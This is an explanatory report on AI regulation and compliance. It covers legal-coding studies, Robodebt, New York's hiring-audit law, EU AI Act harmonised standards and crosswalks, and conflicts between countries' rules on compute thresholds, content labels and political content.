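These figures make the disagreement look worse than it was, because they measure whether the code looks alike rather than whether it gives the same answers. The rule "if A or B, then C" can be written as one line of code or two. The Act's exclusive right to rent out recordings of certain works does not cover computer programs. One coder put that exclusion inside the main rule, while another wrote a general rule with separate exceptions. Both versions were technically sound. The coders also differed in how finely they split the text, with one treating "research or study" as a single term and another breaking it into several.

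Some of the remaining differences were real disagreements about vague or ambiguous wording, which tidying could not settle. Matching files can also contain the same mistake. The researchers therefore recommend a separate legal check, in which coders read each provision in light of the whole Act and its purpose, then test the code against decided cases.

The two-hour meeting probably helped, and any team that writes shared controls could hold one. But there were only three coders, and the sections in the second week may have been easier for them to code the same way.

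Researchers have been moving away from translating law into code word for word. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift towards strategies that treat coding as interpretation and aim to align the code more closely with the law. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for turning a fragment of legal text into a set of formal rules.

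### Does it help to add a lawyer?

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested both parts of the usual advice for avoiding misreadings, which is to choose a clear law and put a lawyer on the team. The study asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a website that advises people about their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two programmers, and six paired a programmer with a law student who had professional legal experience.

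The excerpt lists three kinds of debt that bankruptcy does not cancel: debts from fraud, child support and similar obligations, and student loans. The structure is clear, since courts consider each kind separately, but the exception for student loans is deliberately vague. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would impose "undue hardship". Most US appeals courts require debtors to show that they cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two appeals courts use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

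| What the finished tool did | Programmers only (9 teams) | Programmer and law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice on all three kinds of debt | 1 | 1 |
| Left the user to work out what "undue hardship" means | 6 | 0 |
| Took a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Left out the hardship exception | 1 | 0 |
| Applied a stricter test than the courts do | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

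Thirteen of the fifteen tools therefore got the clear part of the law wrong. Several teams of programmers decided that people could escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. One programmer remarked that this didn't seem right, but the team thought the text meant this. Other tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user mentioned child support, so those users never learned that a student loan might be cancelled.

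The law students mostly understood the statute, but the teams failed to carry that understanding into the code. Most of the students wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their partner, and these plans often left out what should happen after a particular answer or to someone with two kinds of debt. The programmers followed the plan even when the law student asked aloud for something different. In half of the mixed teams, the law student didn't help test the tool.

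The law students made a different error with the vague part of the rule. They assumed that a computer needs sharp categories, so they replaced flexible wording with stricter wording, which was easier to code but left some debtors worse off. Many swapped "minimal standard of living" for the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. Another team's tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities, but judges allow debtors some small comforts, such as a television or a pet.

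In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the partners kept explaining their work to each other. The law student read out passages from court decisions, asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code. The successful team of programmers also argued about the law. One of them looked up the provision and persuaded the other that the three debts were separate.

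The programmers were far too confident in their work. Fifteen of the nineteen said they would let court clerks without legal training use their tool to decide real cases. None of the six law students agreed.

The experiment was limited because the participants were mostly students who finished within an afternoon, and nobody required them to write systematic tests. There were also too few teams for the difference between one success in six and one in nine to show whether lawyers help, though the results do show that adding a lawyer doesn't guarantee success. The trials took place in 2021, when the programmers had no capable language model to consult. A current model could very probably explain how courts interpret "undue hardship", but a team would still have to test the resulting program.

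Testing could have prevented much of the harm. Escher and colleagues found the structural errors by running each tool on invented debtors with different combinations of debts, which a team could have done in a few minutes. The overly strict hardship tests are harder to catch, because whoever writes the test case has to know what judges actually decide.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made a simpler legal error on a much larger scale. From 2016, its online compliance system, known as Robodebt, compared people's benefit records with their income at the tax office and demanded money from those it flagged as overpaid. A person's entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year, so the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

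An invented example with simplified rates shows why this fails. Suppose a woman works for half the year and earns A$26,000, then loses her job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Under the rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

| | Fortnightly income while on benefits | Correct benefit per fortnight | Debt after 13 fortnights |
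|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | A$0 | A$500 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the system would send her a bill for A$5,850. The average is right only for people with a steady income, and people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to have one. If they couldn't produce old payslips to correct the average, the system could still use it.

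The government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts and settled a class action for more than A$1.8 billion. The arithmetic worked as intended, so a faster or more reliable version of the program would only have sent out more false bills. Income averaging could reasonably have been used to choose which records a person should check, but the government wrongly treated it as proof of a debt.

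Escher and colleagues cite research which found that the system's developers could have applied standards that lawyers and officials had given them, but put an efficient, money-saving design first. Other researchers blame political pressure to be "tough on welfare", which may have led to hurried development and little testing. Comparing the software's results with a few correctly assessed claims would have exposed the problem, but somebody with authority would still have had to stop the programme and give up the expected savings.

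### New York's bias ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, an employer must commission an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires this notice at least 10 business days in advance.

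The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Unlike the four-fifths rule, the law sets no threshold, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 satisfies the audit duty by publishing it, though the employer may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could score a perfect 1.0 if the older applicants had the same mix of races and genders as the younger ones. The auditor would have followed the law, but older applicants could not learn about the bias against them from the published result.

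*Null Compliance* also gives the best-known figures from the law's early months. Student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if its output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that employers essentially decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool because a recruiter's opinion counts for more than the software's score.

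A later search had similar results. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers responded to the law by no longer using the tools at all, even though the city was not enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. This may have protected applicants from biased software, but it produced no information about whether the software was biased.

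The New York State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 of the city's enforcement over the two years from July 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Its staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. According to DLA Piper, the department didn't use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office.

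The 17 problems are the clearest evidence from New York that nobody had properly carried out a check. The requirements were specific enough for a second team to find faults in documents anyone could read online. Fines could reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they could hardly deter employers whose violations the city failed to notice.

The department has since appointed a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from 17 November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The new capacity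 makes enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but the department also has to use it to tackle personalised pricing, junk fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

### Evidence in favour of automation

The strongest favourable result comes from ComplianceNLP, the language-model system that caught compliance gaps before a company's staff had flagged them. This is direct evidence that software can find things people miss when thousands of documents each need the same comparison. The Governance-as-Code software matched its human auditors' findings but added none.

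FedRAMP, the US authorisation programme for cloud services, is a larger test. In March 2025 it announced a new route, FedRAMP 20x, in which providers use automated checks to demonstrate much of their security instead of describing it at length. The programme authorised more than twice as many services in fiscal year 2025 as in the year before, but most took the older, document-based route, so automated checks cannot explain most of the increase. The number of authorisations also measures speed, not security. To judge how well the checks work, FedRAMP would have to compare how many security faults emerge later in services that took each route.

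Singapore tried automated testing on AI applications already in use or close to it. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The main lessons were that testers first had to work out which risks mattered for each application, could not count on finding suitable test data, and often needed to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Another was that language models could grade large numbers of answers, but only with careful design and human checks.

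These lessons support automated testing but also show how much human work comes before it. A hospital and a bank could run the same testing software, but each would need its own experts to decide what a dangerous answer looks like. The pilot was a set of case studies, so it does not establish how often, in general, automated tests find faults that manual reviewers miss.

### Which failures could better code fix?

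| Cause of failure | Example | What better software could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading of the rule | Bankruptcy tools that mixed up separate debts | Run test cases for every combination of debts | Supply the correct answer for each case |
| Wrong reading of the rule | Robodebt's averaged income | Use income for each fortnight and refuse to calculate a debt without it | Obtain the records and accept smaller savings |
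| Correct reading, too narrow for the purpose | New York's ratios for race and gender only | Calculate ratios for age or disability too | Change the law and collect the data lawfully |
| Sound check that nobody enforced | Faults that the city missed in published audits | Search employers' websites for missing, incomplete or outdated audits | Investigate employers and impose fines |

Misreadings of the law are the most promising errors to target, especially where the law is clear and a team can write down the right answers in advance. A few dozen test cases could have corrected most of the bankruptcy tools, a modest effort compared with the harm. Language models could help draft such cases, but a lawyer who knows how courts apply the rule should confirm the expected results before anyone sees what the program produces.

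When a measure is too narrow, improving the code can make matters worse by giving people more confidence in the measure. New York could automate its impact ratios perfectly and publish them every day without learning anything about age discrimination. Software could warn that a measure leaves out a group, but only if someone had listed the legally protected groups in it. Legislators should decide whether to make employers collect applicants' ages or disability details, which carries privacy risks of its own.

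New York could automate more of its enforcement. A program could visit employers' websites each month, check the date of every posted audit and list the missing figures, which would free staff from work they did badly by hand. It could not tell whether the law covered a company that posted nothing, because that depends on how much weight recruiters give to a score. An inspector has to learn that by seeing the tool in use and questioning the people who rely on it. In its response to the Comptroller, the department agreed to conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate.

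## Does meeting one rulebook count under another?

Compliance with one rulebook counts in law under another only if the second rulebook gives it some effect, such as a presumption that the company complies or a defence in court. Otherwise the company can reuse its records but still has to convince the second authority. For example, a New York inspector who asks to see a hiring tool at work has no duty to accept a European audit of it instead. The official crosswalks also work this way. A company that has completed Singapore's AI Verify checks will have much of the material it needs for the NIST framework, but no authority has to treat one as proof of the other.

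### What Article 40 of the AI Act offers

The AI Act offers a strong form of carry-over by presuming that providers who follow a harmonised standard meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 40, this presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers, and it begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

An authority can still find that a system breaks the law, but it has to show what is wrong. Without a cited standard, the provider has to explain why its own methods satisfy the Act and may not learn that an authority disagrees until an investigation has begun.

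For biometric systems, the standards also affect who carries out the assessment before sale. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may assess its own system. If the standards don't exist, and the Commission has issued no specifications in their place, the provider must have the system assessed by a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a member state. A credit-scoring system needs only the provider's own assessment, whether or not the standards exist.

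### Two missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The European Commission later reported that the officials had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

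Under Article 41, the Commission could have written its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, although it was considering guidance to fill the gap. Work on the standards had sped up considerably by then, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026), which takes part in the drafting. The standards were still too late for the original timetable, and in July the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

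### The first cited standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. It was the first harmonised standard under the AI Act and covers Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a larger set of standards and not specific to any sector.

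The rest of the set was still in development in late October. According to The European Files, a policy magazine, the 2023 request covered risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as well as quality management. A standard on conformity assessment is also being developed. No cited standard therefore gives a presumption of conformity with any of Articles 9 to 15, which set the core requirements for the systems themselves.

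If the company that sells the bank its credit-scoring system follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that it has proper procedures for testing accuracy, but not that the accuracy it measured is "appropriate" for deciding who gets a loan.

The missing standards are also harder to write. The Commission plans to assess them with a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under that checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, but it should not interpret the legal requirements. A committee would probably have to interpret the word "appropriate" to turn "appropriate" accuracy into a reproducible test. A quality management standard largely avoids this problem because it can require a company to choose and justify its own threshold.

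### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't count

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for satisfying Article 17 of the AI Act, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. Using it would have been a shortcut, since it was already available in 2023 and CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones.

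ISO management standards and the AI Act define risk very differently. In the ISO standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, usually on an organisation's own objectives. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A model that wrongly refuses some creditworthy applicants might pose little risk to the bank's profits but a serious one to those applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess the impact on individuals and society, but it leaves organisations much more freedom than the AI Act does to decide what to do about that impact.

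BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the requirements of Article 17 with the contents of ISO/IEC 42001:

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 provides, according to BSI |
|---|---|
| A strategy for legal compliance, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls the organisation can select |
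| Procedures for managing data | Controls the organisation can select |
| Monitoring of products after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reports of serious incidents to authorities | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it gains if companies decide they need both documents. Its table is also slightly harsh on the ISO standard, since one ISO control covers telling users about incidents. But that control doesn't satisfy the Act, which generally gives a provider no more than 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities. The word "select" also matters, because a provider can't leave out any part of Article 17.

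A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could still reuse its data procedures, internal audits and management reviews in a system built on EN 18286. BSI says the new standard doesn't replace ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate would support the company's argument that it complies, but the authority could decide how much weight to give it.

Alignment with the NIST framework has even less legal force in Europe. Article 40 covers only European standards written at the Commission's request, so a company could implement every NIST subcategory well and still gain no presumption of conformity.

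### Carry-over between EU laws

Compliance carries over much more readily between the EU's own laws. The clearest example is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Under the EU amendment of July 2026, a high-risk system that satisfies those requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. The manufacturer must still meet the rest of Article 15, including accuracy, separately.

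A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is a provider and must have a quality management system. Article 17 treats compliance with the EU internal governance rules that banks already follow as satisfying most of that duty. The bank must still meet separate duties on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. This relief does not extend to software companies that sell the same kind of system to banks.

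Makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, can add the AI Act's quality requirements to the quality system they already run. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where a product law protects people equally well, but it must specify the products, duties and conditions. This would in effect be a legally binding crosswalk. The Commission would have to decide whether meeting one provision is enough for the other, which most published crosswalks leave open.

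The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws. The combined standards would build on the harmonised standards under each law, so most will have to wait for the missing AI standards.

These arrangements work because the same legislators wrote both sets of rules and the same courts interpret them. If the Commission wrongly treated two provisions as equivalent, it could correct the mistake in both.

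### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Companies that make general-purpose AI models have no harmonised standard to follow, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It instead points them to a code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament's research service notes that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

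Under Article 53, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, while a provider that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate. A signatory therefore knows which measures the Commission expects. It may also pay a smaller fine if it breaks the rules, because the Commission must consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine. But in a dispute, the Commission doesn't have to start by presuming that a signatory complied.

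### Legal defences in Colorado and Texas

American states have tried letting companies use an existing framework in their legal defence. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, offered an affirmative defence to companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, as Dhiman describes. The accused company had to prove the defence, and it also had to have found and corrected the violation itself.

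Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A company that bought an ISO certificate mainly to get the defence now has to base its compliance on the new statute.

Texas has a similar defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. It can also avoid liability if it finds the violation through testing, such as deliberate attacks on its own system, even if it follows no framework. The defence has limited use because many of the law's prohibitions apply only to companies that intend the harm, for example by developing a system to discriminate unlawfully. A company whose credit model accidentally disadvantages women would have little need for the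 defence under this law, although other discrimination laws could still apply.

The Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. The law doesn't specify how many of the profile's suggested actions amount to substantial compliance. A company relying on the defence would be wise to record which actions it skipped and why.

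ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify as another recognised framework under Texas law. If it does, certification would help a company defend itself there, but it would not give the company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

### Voluntary rulebooks, contracts and procurement

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and Singapore's AI Verify are voluntary, so they create no legal duty that a company could meet by complying with EU rules. Whether EU compliance counts under them depends mostly on customers. For example, a hospital in Osaka could lawfully accept a supplier's EU technical file as evidence that the supplier follows the Japanese guidelines, or demand a separate report.

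A contract can make a voluntary rulebook binding between the companies that sign it. If a bank in Singapore requires its supplier to complete the AI Verify checks each year, a supplier that stops doing so is in breach of contract, even though no regulator could fine it. A promise to deliver a bias test, a drift report and an incident log is much easier to enforce than a promise to "comply with the NIST framework", which is open to dispute because the framework describes outcomes and sets no minimum. The supplier can also give the same three records to its other customers.

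Governments can do the same on a larger scale when they buy AI. Dhiman reports that US agencies increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline, including in procurement. The law doesn't require suppliers to follow it, but those that ignore it may lose sales. A federal order that had promoted the framework was rescinded in January 2025, but the framework remained in wide use.

Voluntary rulebooks can also matter in court. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at the guidance that careful companies follow. A company that advertises compliance with a framework but doesn't follow it may be liable for misleading customers.

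### Does mutual recognition exist?

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each country accepts certain assessments carried out in the other. The EU has such agreements with several trading partners, including the United States and Japan, for products such as telecommunications equipment. An American laboratory tests a product against the European rules, and the EU accepts the result. The manufacturer avoids testing at a second laboratory but still has to meet both sets of rules, because the agreements generally don't treat them as equivalent.

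Article 39 of the AI Act allows the same arrangement. Assessors from a country that has an agreement with the EU could do the work of notified bodies if they met equivalent requirements. No agreement appears to cover AI Act assessments yet, and one would make little difference for most high-risk systems because providers assess those systems themselves.

Singapore has gone further in the related field of cybersecurity. It labels the security of consumer devices such as smart cameras, and it has agreed with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise one another's labels. The schemes draw on a common technical standard, so officials in each country know what the others have checked.

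AI has few assessments that another country could recognise in this way. AI Verify produces a report with no pass mark, and the NIST framework has no certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 does have one, and accreditation bodies in different countries cooperate so that a certificate issued in one can be trusted in another. But the certificate does not replace an assessment under local law. To recognise each other's AI assessments, two governments would first have to agree on a test and a passing score, and few have set both even for their own companies.

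### Who writes the standards?

Harmonised standards can shift the burden of proof in a dispute about people's rights, so it matters who writes them. Critics had long objected to letting private bodies do so. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made a more specific complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

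Corporate Europe Observatory said that large technology companies dominated the drafting committee, JTC 21, and that outsiders couldn't check who was on it. It wanted the public to see the experts' employers, the minutes and the working documents, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. The European Commission had already answered, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies wrote, only for deciding whether to endorse it.

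The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In a statement reprinted in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, she pointed out that the standards involve discretionary choices about rights as well as technical matters.

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice shaped the argument. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor the work on them in detail. In a case brought by two non-profits, it found in March 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards, even though they were under copyright. Euronews (2024) reported that the ruling cast doubt on how standards bodies, which sell the documents they write, would fund their work.

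The 2024 ruling did not address the drafting process. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argued that these papers are not part of EU law and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On its reasoning, a standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission cites it. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October, so crosswalk writers should now be able to ask it for the text, which they can't do with ISO/IEC 42001.

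CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, before their national members vote on it. They also said they had done more than usual to publicise the AI work, with a dedicated website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. However, their rules keep working documents internal, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attended or whom they work for.

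Outside groups have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group that produced EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU helps fund this work, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC, though the money covers standards of every kind.

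The dispute over industry's dominance is harder to settle. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the Commission has no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" could be a consultant whose clients include a technology company. The questionnaire therefore doesn't rule out the group's allegation, but the group would need the information it requested to prove it.

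The Commission also declined to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that build AI systems and know how they work. This is a good reason to let such companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding their names.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. Anjinho still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made these suggestions public. More openness could still affect the standards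 on data, human oversight and accuracy, which were still being drafted in late October. Those standards involve harder choices about people's rights than EN 18286 does.

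## Where the rules of different countries conflict

Recognising foreign tests would not help a company whose system cannot comply with two countries' laws at once. Such conflicts exist, but they are rarer than people who complain about a regulatory "patchwork" suggest, and many rules that look opposed are compatible.

### A test for conflict

Two rules conflict when no single design satisfies both. If the rules merely differ, a company can often find a design that satisfies both by following the stricter one. When Butt and colleagues merged duties into shared controls, they wrote S(a) for the set of implementations that satisfy duty a. In that notation, rules a and b conflict when S(a) ∩ S(b) is empty.

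American courts use a similar test. California once banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil, while federal rules used other measures to decide when Florida's avocados were ripe. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court held that growers could obey both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. It applied the same reasoning to foreign law in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), where London reinsurers argued that British law allowed the conduct American plaintiffs complained of. The Court found no true conflict because British law did not require that conduct. Under this test, a company can obey both countries' laws when one permits what the other bans.

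Withdrawing a product from the market does not count as a design that satisfies both countries' rules, because if it did, hardly any rules would conflict. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a drug maker could satisfy two incompatible duties by no longer selling the drug.

A company can avoid many conflicts by running separate national versions of its product, such as a chatbot that answers differently when the user is in China. This doesn't work if a rule covers something the company does once for all its markets. Training is the main example, because companies usually use the same trained model in every country.

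Comparing rules two at a time can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a company must keep a single master copy of its records. Country A accepts Dublin or Seoul, country B accepts Seoul or Tokyo, and country C accepts Tokyo or Dublin. Each pair of countries has a city in common, but no city is acceptable to all three. Crosswalks usually compare two rulebooks, so a company that combines several crosswalks into one control set needs to check the result for conflicts.

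### Compute thresholds, roles and deadlines

The EU, South Korea and California use training compute to decide which general-purpose models need extra safety work. Japan's AI Promotion Act sets no compute threshold and no deadline for reporting incidents.

| | Training compute that triggers extra duties | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
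| South Korea | At least 10²⁶, plus two further conditions | Three months after confirmation, in a draft notice |
| California | More than 10²⁶, with further duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Japan | None | None |

According to the law firm Shin & Kim's guide, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), Korea's further conditions are that the system uses cutting-edge technology and is likely to have a wide and significant impact on fundamental rights. Asia Business Daily reported in 2025 that the Korean government knew of no model that had reached the threshold.

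A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below Korea's and California's. The developer can comply with all three sets of rules by measuring its training compute once and applying the EU's safety duties to every model above 10²⁵ operations. This is more than Korea and California require, but it breaks no rule in either place.

Deadlines work similarly, because an authority that allows 15 days will accept a report after two. Deciding what to report is harder. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers a death if the developer lost control of the model, but generally not if a chatbot gave one person fatal medical advice. The Korean deadline, which Baker Botts describes from the draft notice, is part of a scheme for submitting the results of safety work. A control that recorded only "report within 24 hours"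 would omit these distinctions.

Role names are more likely to cause mistakes. For example, one company might train a language model, another might build a translation product on that model and sell the product under its own name, and a law firm might buy the product for its own use.

| Company | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Provider | AI developer | AI developer |
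| Builds and sells the product | Provider | AI deployer | AI provider |
| Uses the product | Deployer | User, with no duties | AI business user |

An American compliance officer who saw "deployer" in both the European and Korean rules could assign the law firm's EU duties to the company that sells the product. NIST's terminology crosswalk with Japan would not help, because it doesn't compare role names. The bank with the credit-scoring system is harder to classify under the Korean rules. It might be a user because it receives an AI service from its supplier, or a deployer because it screens loans for its own customers.

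None of this is a conflict, because the bank can hold different titles in different countries and carry out the duties attached to each. Korea also requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, including those whose AI services have averaged more than a million Korean users a day over three months. They need this representative in addition to any they have in the EU.

### Labels on generated content

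China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. They require visible or audible labels that show people AI made the content, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that record the same fact, the service provider's name or code, and a number for the content. The standard is unusually exact. For example, the characters in a visible label on a picture must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side, and the wording must combine "AI" (or the Chinese term for it) with a Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesised".

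Article 50 of the AI Act also separates marks for machines from labels for people, but it leaves the format more open. Providers must use marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Shin & Kim report that Korea allows ordinary output to carry either a label that people can recognise or one that machines can read, but requires deepfakes to carry a label that users can clearly recognise.

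One picture can satisfy all three countries' rules if it carries a bilingual label of the size China requires, the metadata China requires and a watermark robust enough for Europe. Metadata alone would probably fail the European test, because people often remove it by taking a screenshot. The rules differ but do not conflict, since Article 50 does not forbid extra labels and the Chinese measures do not forbid a watermark.

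Most companies will still prefer separate settings. A designer in Milan who uses AI to draw a cartoon dragon would not want a large Chinese label across it, and EU law doesn't require one. Providers also need to handle China's content number carefully in Europe, because it is personal data if their records link it to a customer.

### Political content in China

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. These services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country.

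China has gone further than most countries in turning this vague standard into numbers. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260-003, told providers to write at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and make sure it refused at least 95% of them. They also needed at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects that included China's political system and history. The model could refuse no more than 5% of those, so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail.

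A company that offered the Chinese version to everyone would not violate the constitutional right to free speech in the United States, which restricts the government and does not oblige a private company to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The company could be in trouble for misleading advertising if it told users that the chatbot was unbiased. The legal position is similar for a small chatbot in Europe.

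The Digital Services Act places a stronger duty on very large services in the EU. Once the Commission designates them, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information. The recitals of the July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, explicitly provide for AI systems that qualify as such services. A search chatbot that hid the massacre from 50 million Europeans would very probably breach this duty, but describing it fully to users in Beijing would break Chinese law.

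For a service of that size, this is a true conflict. A separate Chinese version avoids it, since the Chinese measures don't regulate what a company tells users in Paris. The Chinese version may also need its own model, because China regulates training data and expects public services to use models that its authorities have registered. A company that trained one model to meet Chinese rules and then used it in Europe would have to check that the training had not affected the model's answers there.

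### Neutral models and discriminatory output

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such an ideology. It applies to what agencies buy, so companies that don't sell to them can ignore it, and companies that do can build a separate version for the government.

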